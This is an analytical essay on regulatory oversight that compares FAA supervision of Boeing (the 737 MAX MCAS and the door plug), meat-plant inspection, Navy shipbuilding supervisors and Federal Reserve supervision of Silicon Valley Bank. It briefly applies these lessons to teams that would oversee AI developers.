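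SpaceX's record is the best argument against blaming the contract model. SpaceX worked on the same programme, also at a fixed price, and had completed 12 crewed missions by the time of the inspector general's audit. If limited access made failure likely, SpaceX should have struggled too. But NASA watched SpaceX more closely. Steve Stich, who manages the programme, acknowledged in 2020 that NASA had concentrated on SpaceX because its methods were unfamiliar, and had paid less attention to Boeing's more traditional approach. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SpaceX did better because it was a better company or because it received more scrutiny. It does suggest that an agency can learn a lot under a commercial contract if it makes the effort.

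### Whether employees will talk

A right to question employees is of little use if they give cautious answers that reveal little. An employee with a concern has to judge whether the inspector will understand it, act sensibly and keep the employee's identity private. Employees can judge this better about an inspector they have seen every week for two years than about a stranger, which is one of the better arguments for stationing inspectors on site.

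The evidence for this is indirect. In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. The units with better leadership and closer teamwork had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes. The sample was tiny, and the nurses were talking to colleagues and managers, not to a regulator that could fine the hospital. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of safety.

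People who know each other well may still not speak openly if they expect to lose the argument. NASA and Boeing staff had worked together on Starliner for years before the crewed flight, yet one interviewee told the independent investigators that taking an opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill", The Space Review reports. Several interviewees also brought up frustrating or unprofessional behaviour in meetings without being asked. SpaceQ adds that selective data sharing deepened the mistrust between NASA and Boeing, and that NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew programme felt excluded from important decisions.

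People may also withhold problems from an inspector who can punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which had no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it passes anything on, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports.

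The pilots gained confidentiality and relief from penalties together, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Once NASA has removed the names, the FAA can't ask a pilot further questions, so the reports are better for discovering that a type of problem exists than for getting one airline to fix it. An embedded team usually needs to do both. It could keep its enforcement powers while a separate office without such powers receives confidential reports.

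Confidentiality is harder to provide inside a single firm. If only four engineers knew about a faulty valve, their manager can probably guess which one talked. Inspectors can make guessing harder by routinely meeting privately with everyone in a department, so that no single meeting stands out, and by finding a second source for a complaint before raising it with management.

Laws against retaliation help, but mostly after the damage is done. A worker who wins a case two years after losing a job has still gone two years without it, and colleagues who saw this happen may be less willing to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long prohibited plant owners from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Even so, employees who complained at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in the 1990s said that managers had harassed them. In 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's owner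 to bring in an independent group to oversee how it treated such employees.

Bank supervision relies on a different kind of confidentiality, which protects the firm. The New York Fed explains that supervisors use banks' private information and keep many of their own actions secret. A bank's managers can therefore admit a weakness without alarming its depositors. But the public can't see whether supervisors acted on what they learned. And supervisors who depend on a bank's goodwill for information may become reluctant to risk that goodwill. David Beim, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision in 2009, found its staff excessively deferential to the banks, even though the law entitled them to the information.

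### Whether the team needs a desk at the firm

At a nuclear plant, an inspector has to be on site to hear a pump or smell burning insulation. The case for being on site is weaker when the work is digital. The New York Fed's dedicated teams used to work in offices the banks provided, and for about a decade they spent roughly 90 percent of their hours there. By 2014 the figure had fallen to about 55 percent, and the Fed was moving the teams permanently back to its own building.

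Eisenbach and colleagues explain why the Fed moved its supervisors out of the banks. Supervisors had first moved in to be close to senior managers and internal systems, but technology had made the systems much easier to reach from elsewhere. Teams could also share what they had learned about different banks more easily when they worked beside each other, and the Fed hoped that distance from the banks would make them more independent. Bank employees can also talk to remote supervisors more privately, by telephoning from home, where no colleague will notice.

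The main evidence on the other side comes from Gopalan and colleagues, who found that banks let their capital ratios fall after the OCC closed a nearby field office. But the local supervisors had worked from an office in the area, not from a desk inside each bank, so the finding supports being close enough to visit often more than being based inside the bank.

Being on site also gives a team information that nobody would put in a report. Someone who works in the building may notice that engineers are staying until midnight before a product launch, or hear in conversation that a test has been delayed, and can ask about it that afternoon. Some sensitive systems may be accessible only from inside the firm. When supervisors work remotely through the firm's own systems, managers can check the access logs to see which files the supervisors opened and infer what worries them. A team can reduce this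 problem by copying whole sets of records and searching them on its own computers, if the firm's security rules allow it.

AI developers are more like banks than power plants, since most of their work exists as code, logs and messages. A team overseeing one could probably read much of this material off-site, if it also visited often and kept the right to arrive without notice. The greater danger of remote access is that the team gradually comes to see only what the firm chooses to upload. The team can check for this by regularly choosing a few uploaded records and asking to see, at the firm, the original systems they came from.

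## Decision rights: who can say no

NASA's engineers knew about Starliner's thruster problem, but other people decided whether to fly. An inspector who understands a problem also needs someone who can make the firm act. The weakest power is to advise, because the firm can ignore advice. Recording a finding is stronger, since the firm usually has to answer it. Stronger powers include withholding an approval the firm needs, stopping work under way, and penalising the firm afterwards.

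Officials can halt a factory by withholding approval or by ordering work to stop, but the two powers have different effects when an official does nothing. An aircraft that needs a signature stays in the factory until someone signs, whereas work that can proceed without approval continues if an inspector hesitates to stop it. A small or cautious agency will therefore probably get more from a required approval than from a right to stop work, if the people who sign are independent of the firm.

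One person seldom holds all these powers. In three American industries they are divided as follows.

| Power | Boeing's aircraft | Meat plants | Navy ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a finding | Federal inspectors | The plant's inspectors | The Navy's staff at the shipyard |
| Withhold approval | Federal officials, or Boeing employees acting for them | The plant's inspectors, who can withhold the mark that meat needs before sale | Senior Navy officials, who decide whether to accept a ship with known defects |
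| Stop work | Agency leaders, who can ground a fleet or limit production | Inspectors can stop a line, and their superiors can suspend the plant | Navy contracting officials |
| Penalise | Agency lawyers, who can seek fines | Nobody can impose a fine, but the agency can refer crimes to prosecutors | Navy contracting officials, who can withhold payment |

### How Boeing employees came to sign for the government

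The FAA must approve the design of every American airliner and issue an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The law lets it delegate much of this work, so employees on Boeing's payroll carry out many of the checks and sign on the FAA's behalf.

The most detailed account of this arrangement is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two of the planes crashed. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees (42 by another official count), of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Each engineer had about 62 delegates to oversee, and many also had their own certification work.

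Until 2009 the FAA appointed many delegates individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA gives the authority to the company, which chooses and manages the delegates. Boeing's managers and advisers filtered the delegates' questions before they reached the FAA. This saved the agency time, but FAA engineers heard less from the people working on their behalf.

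The case for delegation is strong. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency, so his estimate may be high, but even 1,000 more employees would be more than 20 times the size of the FAA's Boeing office.

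Flying also became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in a U.S. airline accident. This shows that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but it is weaker evidence for the present system, because most aircraft in service during those years were designed before 2009.

### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

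In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 Max project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated tasks included the plans that covered MCAS. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated them too.

Several delegates knew about warning signs that they never passed on. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes these cases:

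- In 2013 a delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he called the result "catastrophic". More than one delegate knew about this, and none told the FAA.
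- In 2016 a delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that the design broke no requirement.

No rule specifically required the delegates to report any of this. Some did raise concerns, but with colleagues at Boeing, who explained them away.

Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more control over the aircraft, and did not tell the FAA office that oversaw its delegates. The FAA's test pilots knew, because the change affected their test flights, but they did not tell other parts of the agency. Another FAA office, unaware of the redesign, let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. A 2021 review by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that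 the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA could have refused to approve the aircraft at any time before March 2017, but the people with the authority to refuse did not know they had a reason to.

FAA engineers might not have caught the flaw even if they had kept the work. The House report argues that they probably would have if they had known all the details. But in 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly and had not tested how they coped with several alarms at once. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, so FAA engineers might have accepted them too.

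After the first crash, the FAA had much better evidence and the power to ground the aircraft, but it only ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure and gave Boeing time to fix the software. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA's leaders seem to have judged the risk acceptable for the few months a fix would take. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries.

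### Refusals that did not last

FAA specialists did sometimes say no to Boeing. In 2019 they rejected the removal of copper foil from part of the 787's wings. The wings are made of a carbon composite that conducts electricity poorly, and the foil was there to keep a lightning strike from igniting the fuel inside. Boeing had decided the foil was unnecessary and left it off about 40 sets of wings before the FAA agreed. The FAA's Boeing office formally refused the change on 22 February. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision on 1 March.

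Specialists worried that fragments from an exploding engine on the 737 MAX could cut the rudder control cable. A panel of FAA engineers and managers concluded in January 2017 that the design did not meet the minimum standard, and a review board agreed. Senior managers certified the aircraft anyway. The House committee found that the managers had rejected the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

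A manager has to be able to overrule specialists, because they can be too cautious and don't all agree. No accident is known to have resulted from either decision, but both hazards are so rare that a few years without an accident are weak evidence that the decisions were safe. An earlier decision, about the 787's lithium batteries, turned out worse. A former FAA engineer told the committee that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but that managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who approved the batteries without one. After batteries on two aircraft caught fire or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel container.

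Reversals also affect what specialists do next. In an FAA staff survey that ended in 2020, one employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". In the part of the FAA that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But even engineers who disagree with the majority can notice that a refusal that took months of work may be overturned after a week.

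### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each new delegate at companies that design aircraft and to assign its own specialists to advise the delegates. Before the FAA delegates findings about critical design features, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers can face fines if they interfere with a delegate's work.

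These provisions address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA was slow to apply the ones on interference. It issued its instructions to companies in September 2022, and Boeing's revised manual took effect the following June. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations that Boeing had put undue pressure on delegates. Before the new manual, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, although it often left out details the FAA needed. The FAA had closed only 14 of the cases, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

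A delegate who complains may therefore wait a year or more for a ruling, while working for the managers the complaint is about. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the delegates who replied reported undue pressure, and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. In an FAA survey of only 32 people, covered in American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*, 35 percent of delegates, or about 11, described an environment that did not support independence. In 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised how it managed delegates but that they could still face retaliation, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

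### The door plug

By then the FAA had taken back one of the most important delegated tasks. Only its own employees had issued airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft since November 2019, and for new 787s since February 2022. The certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft and collect much of the price, so FAA managers thought delegates were under the most pressure at this point. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft for inspection at any time, but the FAA made it book inspections in advance, which gave inspectors time to do them properly.

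In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, some FAA officials asked to give the task back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The DOT Office of Inspector General analysed the same official's figures for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had been rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three in total between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA could not produce any criteria for returning the authority. The managers behind the request didn't know that colleagues were investigating claims of pressure on Boeing's delegates.

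On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plug fills a space in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died, and the seats next to the hole happened to be empty. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to repair some rivets and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place.

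Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue the certificate, so a government inspector approved an aircraft with no bolts in its door plug. By the final inspection the cabin lining would have hidden the plug, and Boeing had no record that anyone had opened it. Taking the decision away from Boeing strengthened the "decide" link, but the problem was in the "see" link, several weeks earlier in production.

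In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the accident probably happened because Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also blamed the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in how Boeing recorded the removal of parts. The NTSB can advise Boeing and the FAA but cannot require them to change.

In three years, FAA inspectors carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, far more than the 54 that agency policy required. But they rarely worked outside the weekday day shift, and they treated nearly every fault as a separate event. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 violations related to inspection and testing and classified only three as systemic. One violation they classified as isolated concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

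The label matters because Boeing had to find the underlying cause of a violation only if it was labeled systemic. FAA guidance also requires stronger enforcement against repeat violations, but inspectors could not easily identify them in the agency's database and had to rely on memory. At least three times, the FAA accepted a supplier's "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" as an explanation, then approved remedies that changed the supplier's inspections but did not address the mindset.

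After the accident, the FAA used its stronger powers quickly. It grounded 171 similar aircraft within a day and later capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It sent about two dozen inspectors to Boeing's factory and around six to Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product audits in the special review that followed. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that the agency's approach had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork and too little on inspecting the work itself.

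The production limit was probably the most useful of these measures, because it costs Boeing money every month until the company satisfies the FAA, whereas a fine is a one-time payment. The limit is also much less drastic than closing the factory, so the FAA can leave it in place for a long time.

### Returning some authority to Boeing

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX that the delegate thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Two weeks later the FAA let Boeing's delegates resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787, in alternate weeks with its own inspectors. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

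The FAA said that the change would free its inspectors to watch aircraft during assembly. That is a good reason, because an inspector on the production line in September 2023 would have had at least some chance of noticing that workers had opened a door plug. But the DOT Office of Inspector General had recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning any authority, and the FAA had agreed. In its public announcement, the FAA mentioned a review of Boeing's production quality but no such criteria.

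The FAA could also use the alternating weeks to learn how strict Boeing's delegates are, because the factory, the design and the workers are the same from one week to the next. If the FAA's inspectors regularly find four problems per aircraft and the delegates find two, the delegates are probably missing or excusing some. As with the alternating bank examinations, the comparison works only if the firm can't choose who examines what. The FAA could stop Boeing from choosing which aircraft to present in which week by assigning aircraft to inspectors by serial number.

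### Violations at a meat plant

The inspectors at the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, had more power on the spot than the FAA's inspectors have at Boeing. American meat plants cannot sell their products without a federal mark of inspection. An inspector can refuse the mark, tag a dirty machine to forbid its use, or stop a production line. If a plant's problems are serious, the Department of Agriculture can suspend inspection, which closes the plant.

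In the summer of 2024, liverwurst from the Boar's Head plant caused a listeria outbreak that made 61 people ill, ten of whom died. Inspectors had recorded 69 violations there in the year before, including mould, insects and meat residue on equipment, according to records obtained by CBS News. Federal reviewers had warned in 2022 that some conditions could pose an "imminent threat". The department did not suspend operations at the plant until the end of July 2024, after the outbreak had begun, and Boar's Head closed it permanently in September.

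A large plant can collect many minor violations in a year, so we can't conclude from 69 violations that this plant was exceptional. The repetition is more worrying. When an inspector recorded a violation, the plant cleaned the area and kept producing, sometimes until another inspector found a similar problem nearby. Inspectors are supposed to link related violations, and a pattern can justify stronger action, but someone has to decide that the pattern is bad enough to warrant it.

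The inspectors were Virginia state employees working under an agreement with the federal department. They could deal with a dirty machine themselves, but only federal officials could suspend the plant. This may have weakened the response, because the people who saw the mould every week worked for a different organisation from the people who could close the plant. The published records don't show how much difference this made.

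### The Navy's shipyard supervisors

The Navy's Supervisors of Shipbuilding are plant representatives, so their power comes from contracts. They run four offices at or near the main private shipyards, where their staff inspect work, track costs and manage the contracts day to day. They can reject a bad weld and demand that the yard correct it.

In a 2022 report, the GAO found that the supervisors knew the yards well but had limited influence over the Navy's most important decisions about its ships. Programme offices elsewhere in the Navy plan each type of ship, negotiate its price and schedule, and are responsible for delivering it. If a programme office agrees to a schedule the yard can't meet, the supervisor then spends years reporting delays that local staff might have predicted. The GAO recommended that the Navy make more use of what the supervisors know.

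Much can depend on a decision made before a supervisor has anything to inspect. The Navy let construction of the Constellation-class frigate start in 2022, before the design was complete. By 2024 the first ship was about three years late, a delay that careful inspection of welds could not have prevented.

The case for keeping the final say with the programme office is that it can weigh a defect against the fleet's need for the ship, and it knows what else the money could buy. A supervisor with a veto might hold up a ship over faults that the Navy could repair more cheaply after delivery. But the programme office is judging its own schedule, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Letting the supervisor record an independent opinion before the Navy signs a contract would leave the decision with the programme office but make it harder to ignore what the yard can do.

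### Why officials leave powers unused

Delay is immediately expensive. The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. An official who stops production unnecessarily will hear about it the same day from the firm, and perhaps from members of Congress whose constituents work there, but nobody will know if a stoppage prevents an accident. Even an official who cares only about safety may hesitate, because an agency that orders a few mistaken stoppages can lose the trust it needs to order another.

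Officials also have to guess whether their superiors will support them, and the reversal over the 787's wings gave the FAA's engineers reason to doubt it. An agency can reduce this doubt by requiring managers to give written, technical reasons whenever they overrule a specialist. Otherwise, specialists have to guess at the reasons, even when they are good. Naval Reactors largely avoids this problem because its director has both the technical staff and the authority to decide.

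An official may also lack a suitable power between a warning and a shutdown. Suppose a fault, if real, will cause $500 million of harm, and closing the plant to fix it would cost $10 million. Closing the plant is worthwhile only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 2 percent (10 ÷ 500). If an inspector could instead prevent the harm by taking one machine out of use for a day, at a cost of $100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.02 percent. For a fault with a 1 percent chance of being real, closing the plant would cost more than the $5 million it is expected to save, but stopping the machine would cost far less. An inspector who can only warn or close the plant will issue a warning. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors can't estimate such probabilities so precisely, but the gap between the thresholds explains why inspectors are likely to use a moderate power much more often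 than a shutdown.

Meat inspectors have moderate powers, such as tagging a machine, but these apply to only one machine or batch at a time. They have no moderate power for dealing with a plant that keeps getting dirty. A fine that grew with each repeated violation might serve this purpose, but the Department of Agriculture has no authority to impose one.

But fines have to be large enough to matter. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million to settle a series of investigations, and risked paying up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. In 2018 the company's gross profit was nearly $20 billion, or about $12 million every five hours. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in 2020 that the FAA had not yet demanded any of the additional money, although Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations. The FAA collected $5.4 million of the additional money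 in 2021. A penalty that small cannot do much to change a company's behaviour, and slow collection gives the company even less reason to take the next one seriously.

Even officials with suitable powers may not use them if every problem looks minor on its own. One puddle in a meat plant or one misplaced tool in an aircraft does not justify a shutdown. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were also slow to move from criticism to stronger action. An agency can decide beforehand how many similar findings in a year will trigger the next step, so that an inspector doesn't have to decide when to escalate and take the blame for it. The firm would also know what to expect. But this requires a database that can identify repeated findings, which the FAA did not have.

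## Reporting inside government: from the inspector to the person who can act

Most inspectors can't order an expensive repair themselves. They have to persuade a superior, who may have to persuade someone else, and the problem can grow in the meantime. This process is unusually easy to see in bank supervision because, after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, officials released records they normally keep secret, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of the failure explains.

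### The path of a concern

A serious concern about a large bank usually goes through these steps, from an examiner at a regional Federal Reserve Bank to the Board in Washington.

| Step | What happens | How the concern can slow down or weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Note | An examiner writes down a weakness | The examiner mentions it to the bank only as advice |
| Team discussion | Colleagues, managers and Board staff compare views | They keep only what everyone can support |
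| Finding | The Reserve Bank sends the bank a letter | The letter describes the problem vaguely |
| Deadline | The bank proposes a plan and carries it out | Supervisors treat progress as if it were a repair |
| Rating | Supervisors lower the bank's rating | They hesitate to contradict a recent rating |
| Enforcement | Officials and lawyers draft an agreement or order | Each office asks for changes or more evidence |

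The Fed classifies its findings as "matters requiring attention" or the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". The mildest enforcement action is a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which the bank promises specific fixes. Formal orders are public, and the Fed can fine a bank that disobeys one.

A Reserve Bank is allowed to issue findings and ratings by itself, but its staff usually seek the Board staff's agreement before changing a rating. They need the Board staff's approval for enforcement against a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The Board's staff also grade each Reserve Bank's supervision every year, which gives the Reserve Bank another reason to defer to them. For 2022, they gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks, including SVB, the top grade, "Strong".

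Discussion catches mistakes, but requiring everyone to agree can block justified actions. Suppose five offices consider an enforcement action, and each independently reaches the right view four times in five. If all five must agree, they will approve only 33 percent of justified actions (0.8⁵) and almost no unjustified ones. If three votes are enough, they will approve 94 percent of justified actions and 6 percent of unjustified ones. Real offices influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but seeking consensus will tend to avoid false alarms by letting real problems through.

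### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

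The dates below come from the *Executive Summary* and other chapters of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, and from the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Fed's Office of Inspector General.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners issue a finding on liquidity risk but give the bank's liquidity the highest rating |
| February 2021 | Examiners issue urgent findings on computer systems and tell SVB that they are pursuing an enforcement action, which the Fed later drops |
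| May 2021 | Examiners again rate the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity strong |
| 2 November 2021 | A new, larger team issues six findings on liquidity; around the same time, officials postpone the year's ratings by six months |
| 31 May 2022 | The team issues urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | The Board's surveillance staff name SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses on bonds |
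| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors lower SVB's ratings for the first time since at least 2017 and plan a memorandum of understanding |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding on SVB's interest-rate model but leave a further downgrade until early 2023 |
| 1 December 2022 | The team warns senior officials that liquidity would be SVB's greatest weakness in a recession |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Board of Governors on rising interest rates and use SVB as an example |
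| 8–10 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss, customers withdraw about $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closes the bank the day after |

The liquidity examination took 78 days from its start to the letter with the six findings. Supervisors lowered the ratings 288 days later, and the memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed 205 days after that. Supervisors therefore found and recorded these problems in about the first 14 percent of the 571 days. They did other useful work in the remaining time, including the governance examination, but SVB faced no enforcement action.

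Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were classed as requiring immediate attention, yet five of those had been open for more than 16 months. Only one of the 31 concerned the bank's management of interest-rate risk, and it had been open for less than four months.

Supervisors had known about that risk for years but had described it mildly. SVB had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020 and 2021, examiners raised weaknesses in this area only in written advice or spoken comments, which don't oblige a bank to act.

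Supervisors also accepted SVB's description of its cash shortfall as "operational", although the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the bank was apparently breaking a regulation. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and by the end of August it was about $18 billion short under its own test. In October the bank changed its assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look at it in 2023.

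### Why stronger action came late

In the autumn of 2021, the new team considered lowering SVB's governance rating, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Officials at the Board and the Reserve Bank decided they needed more evidence before contradicting their colleagues. SVB's profits also made the weaknesses look less urgent. When supervisors finally began to draft the memorandum, they delayed it to see whether the next examinations would add anything. Because a large bank always has another examination coming, it can always seem reasonable to wait.

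Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required either. In 2021 staff dropped the action on computer systems partly because they thought policymakers would not support it.

The two official accounts differ on how much this pressure mattered. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the April review, which puts part of the blame on policies that predated him. His staff finished it in less than seven weeks, and he had been in charge since July 2022, so he was partly judging his own division. The Inspector General blamed the supervisory staff more and did not blame a less assertive culture, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. Clearer procedures would probably help if staff were simply too cautious, but would help much less if staff had correctly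 guessed that their superiors didn't want strong action.

The delay mattered because SVB's position was worsening fast. Its unrealised losses on bonds grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than its $15.5 billion of capital. Postponing the ratings lost months in which the bank could have reduced its risk at a much lower cost.

Still, sending the memorandum in September 2022 would probably not have saved SVB. The draft covered the board, risk management, computer systems, liquidity, suppliers and internal audit, but did not list interest-rate risk as a separate subject. Sending it might have led SVB to arrange emergency borrowing, which the Fed's reviewers thought could have made the failure more orderly but would probably not have prevented it. Supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory. They were slow to act on the problems they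 had found, and they missed the most dangerous combination, which was large hidden losses and depositors who could all withdraw their money at once.

### Clearer rules, then a higher threshold

A year after SVB failed, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concluded that the Fed's procedures for moving from a concern to enforcement were often unclear or not specific, and that this may have delayed action. GAO recommended adding measurable criteria, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024). It also asked Congress to consider triggers that force regulators to act on unsafe practices before a bank loses capital. A 1991 law already requires action when a bank's capital falls too low, but SVB's reported capital looked healthy because most of its losses on bonds didn't count. In 2011, GAO had recommended that regulators consider other triggers. Regulators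 considered them but added none, GAO told the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

In a second report that November, GAO added that the Fed had no enforceable rule on how banks should govern themselves, which may have delayed stronger action against SVB. The Fed neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. GAO also criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for having no formal meetings to consult examination teams before making decisions about escalation. The FDIC supervised Signature Bank, which also failed that March. The remedy for too much discussion at the Fed is therefore to keep the meetings but require them to end in a decision.

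Barr responded to SVB's failure by calling for faster and more forceful supervision. After Bowman replaced him in 2025, the Fed changed direction. It issued a statement of operating principles in October 2025 and a revised version in April 2026 (Guynn and Williams, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026).

Under the April version, examiners can issue a finding on safety grounds only if a weakness has caused significant financial harm or, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of significant harm". Enforcement for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. Examiners can still raise lesser problems as observations, which the bank may ignore. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, supervisors will normally treat the weakness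 as an observation too. They will also usually rely on the bank's own auditors to confirm that a repair is complete. They will need a senior official's approval to compare a practice across several large banks.

Supervisors have already closed or downgraded "a number of" older findings to match the new principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judges that the April changes favour the banks on balance. The Fed updated the wording again on 24 September 2026.

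Bowman says the Fed is not narrowing its focus "but sharpening it", as quoted in Reg Report's *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). SVB supports her argument, since many of its 31 findings concerned matters like passwords, suppliers and data governance, and only one concerned the risk that helped destroy the bank. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had come to resemble management consultants and needed better priorities more than they needed to be tougher. Some of the April changes should also make findings clearer. Examiners must describe each problem in plain language, and their written criticisms can't differ materially from what they told the bank at the final meeting.

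But the higher threshold could have made it harder to act early on SVB's interest-rate risk. In 2020, with interest rates near zero, an examiner would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026) reports that Bowman has criticised findings about immaterial breaches of a bank's limits. SVB's breaches of its interest-rate limit probably looked immaterial until rates rose. Fed staff supervising SVB had already been slow to act because they thought they needed more proof. The Fed could have told examiners to concentrate on financial risks without also requiring more proof before they issue a finding.

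### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed had this problem before the San Francisco Fed did. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim and his colleagues interviewed about two dozen people, mostly Fed staff, who described deference to the banks, a fear of speaking up, and a search for consensus that watered down concerns. Some staff waited to learn what their boss thought before giving an opinion. Beim recommended hiring more experts who would challenge the banks and their own managers. The official inquiry into the crisis later made the report public.

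His evidence comes from interviews with people looking back on a disaster, and they may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. But supervisors criticising their own workplace had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

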